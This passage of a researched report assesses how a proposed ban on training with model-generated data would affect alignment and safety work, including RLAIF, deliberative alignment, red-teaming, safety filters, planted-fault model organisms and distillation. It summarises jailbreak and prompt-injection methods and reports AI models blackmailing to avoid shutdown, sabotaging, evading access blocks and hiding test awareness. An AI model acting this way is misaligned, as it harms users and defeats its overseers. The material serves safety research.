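That comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The team told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains the objection over an equally harmless one that dodges the question. The older human labels were collected under instructions that didn't mention evasiveness, and crowdworkers had tended to reward it. New human labels collected under the revised instructions might have closed some of the gap. Still, a dozen or so written principles, which anyone can read, did at least as well on harm as a large collection of human labels.

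Some parts of Constitutional AI mattered less than its name suggests. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them did not noticeably change how harmless its revisions were. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores either, although the team thought it made the answers more varied. The method's results came mostly from the model-written revisions and comparisons, and the test clause would prohibit training on either.

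### AI feedback without a constitution

Constitutional AI used AI judgments for harmlessness and human judgments for helpfulness, so it did not show what happens when a model does all the judging. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training with a model's preferences. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. How well RLAIF works then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how any difference between them affects the trained model.

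In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared human and AI feedback. They trained a small PaLM 2 model once with human preferences and once with preferences from the large PaLM 2 model. Because models tend to favour an option for its position, the team showed the large model each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Human judges then compared the trained models with each other and with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

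| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: judges preferred it to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: judges preferred it to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judges rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained with AI feedback won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. AI feedback was clearly better on harmlessness. The team estimated that AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

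One reason a model could stand in for people so well is that people often disagree with each other. The large model's choices matched human preferences on 78% of summaries, while human raters in the original dataset agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. On helpfulness, its best score was just 69%, yet the model trained on its labels did as well as the one trained on human labels. Training seems to tolerate many disagreements if they don't all point in the same direction.

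If they point in the same direction, training can amplify them. Lee and colleagues warn that a labelling model can pass on its biases, and they consider carefully trained human experts the gold standard for medicine, law and employment. A rule based on this concern would require human judgment in certain fields and would be much narrower than a ban on model-generated data.

The size of the labelling model also matters. On summaries, the large model's labels matched people's 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a medium model and 63% for the smallest. But even the smallest, which was the same size as the model being trained, produced useful labels, and judges preferred the model trained on them to the baseline 68% of the time.

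The same team also tried a direct variant that uses no reward model or labelled comparisons. Each time the model in training writes an answer, another model rates it from 1 to 10, and the rating is used immediately as the training signal. The rating is an average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judging model gives each one. If it gives 20% to a six, 50% to a seven and 30% to an eight, the rating is 7.1, or about 0.36 when rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

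The direct variant beat the baseline on 74% of summaries and 66% of helpful dialogues. Judges also preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those from the version with a same-sized labeller and a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on the starting model's answers, and as further training changes those answers, it has to score text unlike the text it was trained on. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting model had identical weights, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings of its own answers.

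A ban on synthetic datasets would cover little in the direct variant, because no one passes on a file of labels or keeps any text from the judging model. An inspector would have to read the training code or its logs to discover that a model had supplied the scores. The test clause does cover the direct variant, but mainly because the method samples answers from the model being trained, as ordinary RLHF also does. If lawmakers exempted a model's own answers, the legality of the direct variant would depend entirely on whether a momentary score counts as "data".

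This way of training has since spread beyond preferences between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes developers using model judges to score answers against rubrics (lists of criteria) in subjects where no program can check the answer.

### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the model in training is never shown the principles and has to infer them from the revised answers and scores it is trained on. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that also teaches the text of the rules to OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

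People at OpenAI write a safety specification for each kind of sensitive request. OpenAI then gives a reasoning model with no safety training a prompt together with the relevant specification, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also consult the specification, filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the specification from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the same specifications.

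No person writes or labels any of the reasoning or answers, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because standard safety training depends heavily on human labels. The human-written specification governs the whole process, but the developer deletes it before training, and the training data contains a model's discussion of it instead. If a ban were based only on who wrote the training data, none of the human contribution would count, except perhaps the prompts.

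OpenAI reported that o1, the first model in the series, refused more malicious requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones. One example shows why the reasoning might help. A user asked, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, identified the cipher as an attempt to get around its rules, and refused. But o1 differed from the models it was compared with in more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from this method.

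*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of a later version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The older training taught models to decide whether to refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The o3 model gave full details for igniting a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

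The later version judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

> reward = helpfulness × safety

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a detailed answer that breaks the rules might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that suggests safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer what help it safely can.

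To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tried both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with the new safety training was safer on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Both versions learned from model-written answers and model-generated scores, so the improvement came from a better definition of what to reward. People worked out that definition, but the training that applied it would be illegal under the test clause.

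### Anthropic's constitution and *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic has similarly moved from an early constitution that listed separate principles to a long document, dated January 2026, that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says that data Claude generates from this constitution can be used to train future versions of Claude, and that this shaped how it wrote the constitution, which has to serve as both training material and a statement of ideals.

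The ban might cover the constitution itself. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models as contributors, although Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. If Claude wrote even one sentence of it, the ban's words "in whole or in part" could prohibit Anthropic from training a model on the document.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of training on this kind of data. The work began with fictional tests in which earlier models had behaved badly. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

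The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several model-written datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
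| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak. Every example showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests, but the model learned little from copying the right action. To get the better answers in the third row, the team added instructions about honesty and respect for rules to the prompt, then deleted them before training, much as OpenAI deletes its specification.

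The advice dataset did as well as the largest dataset with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though it looked nothing like the tests. In its conversations, the user is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the AI only has to talk it through with them. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit. By contrast, training on dilemmas like those in the tests can mostly hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

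To make the advice data, the team split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem. Claude drafted each user's message and then improved it. Claude then answered the message, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Skipping the revision of the user's message made little difference. Without the final rewrite of the answer, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

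So nearly all the benefit came from having Claude Sonnet 4 revise model-written text to follow a document written mostly by people. Claude Sonnet 4 had itself misbehaved in 22% of the tests, but it could write better advice than its conduct would suggest because it had the document to follow. This is an example of the bounded refinement described earlier.

The team never tried a human-written version of the data, so the experiments don't show that a model had to write it. Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, or a little over a year's work for one person at the writing speed assumed earlier. The search for the right dataset might be harder to replace, because the team tried many variants before finding one that worked so well, and people would have had to write each one.

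Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which look like ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large, well-made set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt with blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

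### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

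This is a general judgment, not a new experimental result, but it comes from people who have close access to the models and no obvious reason to disparage their employer's methods. It also fits most of *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on near-copies of the tests failed to generalise. Kutasov and colleagues present the advice data as an exception worth learning from, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

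OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is harder to reconcile with their results. OpenAI trained a model on existing collections of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whichever collection it was trained on. Documents about bad behaviour did make it behave worse in situations that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

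The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so either result could be more typical. Anthropic's documents described Claude specifically, which may have helped the model connect them with itself. OpenAI calls its findings early and still hopes other versions will work. For now, Anthropic's large improvements are good evidence that model-written data can change behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but not that it usually does.

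None of these sources attributes the failures to a model having written the data. Kutasov and colleagues think that wherever safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on habits from pretraining, including those of the rogue AIs in science fiction. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) likewise traces unsafe behaviour to the base model. Supporters of a ban could still take some comfort from the failures, since stopping unreliable safety training gives up less than stopping reliable training.

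Claude 4's safety training left a gap because most of the data consisted of standard RLHF conversations without tools. The model misbehaved when it could send emails and act on its own. Adding tools and more varied instructions to existing harmful requests made the model improve faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though it never needed the tools. People could also write data to fill such gaps, but they would have to notice each one first, and models keep gaining new abilities that create more.

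## Model-written attacks used to test and train safeguards

Developers find many of these gaps by red-teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. At first, people wrote these attacks, and Anthropic collected 38,961 of them for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models can now write far more, which developers can use to test a model, train a separate filter that guards it, or train the model itself. The test clause allows the testing but forbids both kinds of training.

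### One model attacks another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier reads each exchange and flags harmful answers. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Gopher also wrote the questions, prompted only with the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone.

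The attacking model generated half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. A person writing one question a minute would need about four working years to write as many. Some of the flagged answers also pointed to a cause. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, and the team found 546 copies of it in the training data. Because such classifiers make mistakes, the team recommends checking the flagged answers further.

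To raise the success rate, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that drew offensive answers. More than 40% of the questions then succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well and the attacker rarely tried anything else. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, of the kind used in RLHF, made its questions about as varied and effective as a set of 2,598 written by paid human adversaries.

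The people and the attacker also found different faults. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive answers, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. The people relied more on open provocation, with about 36% of their questions being offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% of the attacker's.

### Training against the attacker

Perez and colleagues suggested training the target model on its failures but left that to later work. OpenAI now includes this training when building its main models. The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) specialises in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will obey them. OpenAI also counts a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions as prompt injection, and calls these direct injection.

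OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defender models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks while still completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

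Once trained, GPT-Red could also successfully attack systems it had never trained against, including an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of that model. One kind of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered had a success rate that reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, but it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

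A model that trains against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's habits, so these figures could overstate its robustness. OpenAI addressed this in its next round of tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A longer, multi-turn test also used attackers that were new to Astra and quite different from those in its training. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too, which is good evidence that the training taught it to resist more than the attacks it had already seen.

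Outside testing found a smaller improvement than OpenAI did. In OpenAI's tests of injections hidden in outside material, the defense success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. When the security firm Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a reduction by a factor of about three. The two tests measure different things, but Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to the remaining risk because a real attacker can usually try more than once.

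### Filters trained from a list of rules

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a second one to block dangerous conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters for Claude, using Constitutional AI's idea of turning written rules into training data. The rules list permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, they permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

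A model without harmlessness training writes requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software and other models then translate, rephrase and disguise the examples. The team also prompts a model with descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asks it to invent new attacks. The team trains one filter on requests and another on answers, and includes a pool of harmless material to reduce false alarms. The answer filter scores the text as Claude writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

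The team first had about 183 active participants attack a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. None of the attacks described in the participants' 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product.

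The team therefore built a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty, which paid people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak.

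Sharma and colleagues compared these filters with a simpler option, instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter without additional training. This option would remain legal under the test clause, but the trained filters blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. They also improved as the team added more synthetic data and more kinds of disguise.

The original filters judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a filter that evaluates both together, which they again trained on synthetic data. To reduce computation, they added a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger filter. The table compares the versions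 they built, all of which people then attacked.

| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

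The saving in computing power is clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the fall is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the older design. At the older design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaches. Finding only one is encouraging, but luck could explain some of the difference. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

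### Models with planted faults

Red-teaming can show that a model has a fault, but finding none may only mean the search was poor. Researchers can test a search method on a model whose fault they already know. They train the fault into the model themselves and call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these models by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. The faults include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained half the models on 40,000 synthetic documents per fault, each describing a fictional evaluation in which the model had shown the fault. They credit this approach to Marks and colleagues (2025). The other half trained on 6,000 model-written conversations per fault, of which 3,000 showed the fault and the rest were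 ordinary.

Many of the models admitted to the fault when asked, which made them too easy to catch. The team therefore had one model press them for confessions and another rewrite the confessions to leave out the fault, then trained the faulty models on the rewritten answers. An AI investigator questioned each finished model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

The investigator included the right answer 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. This tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Another tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. Someone using that tool on a model with unknown faults could not tell that it was making the search worse.

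With the best tool, the investigator identified the fault in more than 80% of its attempts on models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. Faults that arise naturally could be harder to find than those introduced by either method, so the percentages are more useful for ranking tools than for predicting how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed.

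*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained so that researchers can study silent awareness of tests. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write documents about fictional models that print a marker whenever they think someone is testing them. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it not to mention any suspicion of a test. If a commercial model had this fault, its good behaviour during red-teaming would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations among the limits on its results for Astra.

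### Testing and training under the test clause

If a developer only records the harmful answer that a model-written attack produces, it is testing the target rather than training it, so the test clause does not apply. Anthropic can keep running its automated behavioural audit, which found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI can also keep the tests it wrote after Astra had finished training. In one test, a warning or an access error blocks the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

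If the developer adds the same exchange to a filter's training set, it breaches the clause, because the filter is an AI model and AI models wrote the text. The developer might argue that the probe in Anthropic's newer system is too simple to count as an AI model, but it could not argue this about the larger filter behind the probe. Training the target on the exchange is also a breach, as is training a research model to have a fault, even if that model never leaves the laboratory.

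A ban on training with model output would also limit testing, because the best testing tools are trained that way. GPT-Red learned from its own attacks, so OpenAI could not legally have built it under the ban. Perez and colleagues used a classifier trained on conversations between people and chatbots, which models wrote "in part". Developers could still ask an ordinary model to write attacks, as in the first Gopher experiment. When OpenAI tried this on ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer of them than GPT-Red did and used more tokens.

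After a test exposes a fault, the developer could legally delete 546 copies of a joke from the training data, since that adds no model-written text. The developer could also block a phrase or change the chatbot's instructions. But the clause forbids the most direct repair, which is to train the model on the attack that exposed the fault.

The distinction would also be difficult to enforce by inspecting data. A file of attacks looks the same whether a developer uses it for testing or for training, so an inspector would need reliable records of each training run. Export controls on intrusion software raise a related difficulty, because defenders need many of the same tools as attackers.

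### Could people write the attacks?

Supporters of a ban could answer that developers should pay people to write the attacks, as they did before 2022. Their best argument is that automated attackers can't identify harms missing from the list they are given. Gaikwad (2026) argues this in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, while accepting that automated attackers search a given list faster and more cheaply than people. People tend to notice the harms they know from their own surroundings, and the standard lists come mostly from English-speaking developers.

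To test this, Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. None of its English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages were (9.3%). Software translated the requests and another model judged the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors. Even so, a developer who tested only in English would have found no unsafe answers.

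This is a good reason to employ testers from many countries, but not to have them write every example. Once someone notices that a language is missing, a model can produce thousands of attacks in it, and Sharma and colleagues already use translation to vary their training data. Gaikwad also wants people to extend the list and automated tools to search it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a similar division of labour. It found that automated attacks generally did better on tasks that needed systematic search, while people sometimes did better on tasks that needed creative reasoning.

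People find attacks much more slowly than models do, and the gap matters more as models improve. In OpenAI's comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, though people had chosen the scenarios in advance. People spent about 1,700 hours finding one serious breach of Anthropic's newest filter system. Failed attempts can still help train a filter to recognize attacks, but successful ones show where it is weak, and one success is very little to train on. OpenAI says human exercises can't supply the volume or variety of attacks that training requires.

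How long it would take people to write the data for planting faults in models depends on the method. At half an hour each, one person would need ten years to write 40,000 documents, but about nine months to write the 3,000 conversations that show a fault. Training on the conversations also produces models that are harder to audit, so a well-funded laboratory could continue some of this research with human writers.

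The work would also be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. A filter has to learn from forbidden answers as well as forbidden requests, so people would have to write both. Writing abuse and threats day after day would clearly put their mental health at risk. For chemical weapons, developers would have to pay chemists to write usable instructions. Developers must also secure such text when a model writes it, but fewer people have to read it or learn how to produce it.

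Even with enough willing writers, people could replace only the attacker's side of the conversation. A filter on requests could learn from human attacks with human labels, and it might provide much of the protection. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a request filter cut the success rate of attacks from about 14% to 2%, and adding a filter on answers cut it to 0.5%. Their request filter was trained with synthetic data, so one trained only on human data might do worse. The answer filter is harder to replace because it has to recognise harmful text written by a model, and under the test clause it could train only on people's imitations of that text.

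## Distillation: training one model on another's output

Distillation, in the broad sense, means training a student model on the output of a teacher model. Most of the methods described so far fit that description, including a filter that learns from text another model wrote. In the original, narrower technique, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities and might never train on text the teacher had written. That version has its own uses in alignment, and it is harder to define in a ban.

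### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a large model, or of several models averaged together, in one small enough to run cheaply. A classifier gives every possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

> probability of answer i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all answers j)

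Here z is a score and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher model scores a photo of a car 2 for "car", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the less likely answers count for more.

A human label would record only that the photo shows a car, while the teacher's probabilities also show that a car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot. If a student starts by giving each answer a probability of one third, a training step on the human label lowers the scores of "lorry" and "carrot" equally. A step on the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1, lowers "carrot" nearly three times as much as "lorry".

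The student can learn from both sources at once. Training then minimises this loss:

> loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q of the correct answer)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The first term uses the raised temperature for both models, and the second uses a temperature of 1. The first term is multiplied by T² because raising the temperature reduces its effect on the student's weights by about that factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small w, which makes the student rely more on the teacher than on the labels.

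"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images. After an adjustment that made it more likely to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned their shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

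When the teacher is a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. A student trained on text that the teacher wrote learns from only one random draw at each position. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same loss as the full probabilities at temperature 1, but each example carries less information. Text is easier to obtain, however, because anyone with access to a chatbot can collect it.

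### When people wrote every word

A teacher can supply probabilities for text it did not write. Hinton and colleagues found that distillation worked well on the teacher's original training data. A developer could therefore run a teacher over a novel, record its probabilities for each next token, and train a student to predict those probabilities from the same text. All the text in the training set would be human-written, and only the target probabilities would come from a model.

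A law that defined synthetic data as machine-written text would not cover this. The test clause covers it if "data" includes probabilities. That reading is stronger here than it was for the scores in reinforcement learning, because a score is one number for a whole answer, while the probabilities specify what the student should predict at every word. Enforcement would be difficult in either case, because a developer can run the teacher alongside the student and never save the teacher's output. If the training text were a novel, an inspector who opened the dataset might find nothing else.

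Anthropic used the technique for alignment early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt to make a model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt took up space and computing power in every conversation. To make its effect permanent, the team placed it before samples of existing text, half of them general pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions with their answers. They ran a 52-billion-weight model over each sample and stored the 50 most likely next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. They then removed the prompt and trained models to produce the same probabilities from the text alone.

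For each sample of about 1,500 tokens, the team stored roughly 75,000 probabilities and no model-written sentences. They trained students of every size on the large model's probabilities, which also passed the behaviour to smaller models. The team found that mild interventions of this kind helped larger models more and did not reduce their general performance.

Prompt distillation also works with text. In one experiment in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model reasons through a problem on a scratch pad, and the researchers keep only its final answer and train the same model to give that answer directly. OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's advice data follow this pattern, since both companies deleted the guiding instructions before training.

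Developers can distil judgment as well as behaviour. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a cheaper reward model to imitate an expert grader whose assessments are good but costly. The reward model sees the expert's comments on an answer and writes its own assessment. The researchers discard any assessment that mentions the comments and train the model on the rest. This closed about 80% of the performance gap, and the expert's comments alone worked as well as comments with scores. A human expert could supply the comments, but the reward model would still train on assessments it had written itself, which the test clause forbids.

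### Making dangerous knowledge harder to recover

Developers want to remove some abilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, from finished models. Methods for this, called unlearning, usually suppress the ability without deleting it, so a little more training on the relevant material brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distillation could make the removal last.

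The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one case, they trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They first trained this bilingual model to match, almost perfectly, the output of a model that had never seen Korean. When they then trained it on Korean text, it relearned the language quickly. A network that started from random weights and trained on the same output learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

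In practice, no clean model exists to copy. The team therefore suppressed the Korean with three standard unlearning methods and used the resulting models as teachers. Students that started from random weights were again much harder to retrain, because the teachers' output contained little of the Korean that remained in their weights. The benefit depended on how well the unlearning worked. When the team tried to remove multiplication and division, one method left 6.8% accuracy on those problems, compared with 1.3% for a better one, and the first method's student was less resistant to retraining.

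Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

> student's starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed model's weights + α × β × random noise

The student is an exact copy of the suppressed model when α is 0 and pure noise of strength β when α is 1. More noise removes more of the hidden ability but makes the repair by distillation take longer. The strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but used 60% to 80% as much computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, but the method also made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

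*DUET* (2026) deals with a simpler attack, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. A prompt tells the teacher model not to reveal certain knowledge, and the student learns to behave the same way without the prompt. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the attack largely defeated the teacher but not the student, which had no earlier prompt to ignore.

Lee, Foote and colleagues trained student models on ordinary text, with the suppressed model's probabilities as targets. The test clause forbids this if it covers probabilities. Developers could still filter out the dangerous material and retrain, but they would have to label the whole pretraining set, which Lee, Foote and colleagues consider often infeasible at scale.

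### Subliminal learning

The student recognised 3s without ever seeing one, which shows that a teacher can pass on more than the training examples appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, found that this can also happen through plain text.

The team told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded any reply that was not a plain list. The team trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it in various ways for its favourite animal. The model answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

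A second experiment used a more dangerous trait. Training on insecure code had made a GPT-4.1 teacher broadly misaligned, and it sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The team had this teacher write lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of harmless teachers. Training on the teacher's worked solutions to maths problems also made students misaligned, even after the team had filtered out wrong and suspicious solutions.

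The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student had the same base model. Numbers generated by one model had little effect on an unrelated model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, which the team attributes to their shared initial weights.

A theorem in the paper explains the condition. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) describe how the model's output on prompt x responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J(x)Δ. Suppose a student starts from the same original weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's output, using squared error. Its change in weights is proportional to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, which points at least partly the same way as the teacher's:

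> Δ · (student's change) ∝ average of |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was the direction that most increased the preference for owls, any movement along it increases that preference in the student too. With different starting weights, J(x) differs between the two models and the argument fails. The theorem covers a single tiny step, but the effect seems to extend well beyond that. In a further experiment, a student network copied three meaningless extra outputs of a digit-recognising teacher, using only images of random noise. It then classified more than half of real digits correctly.

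Later work found that the effect can be fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a data-poisoning attack based on the same idea that still worked after a different model had paraphrased every example.

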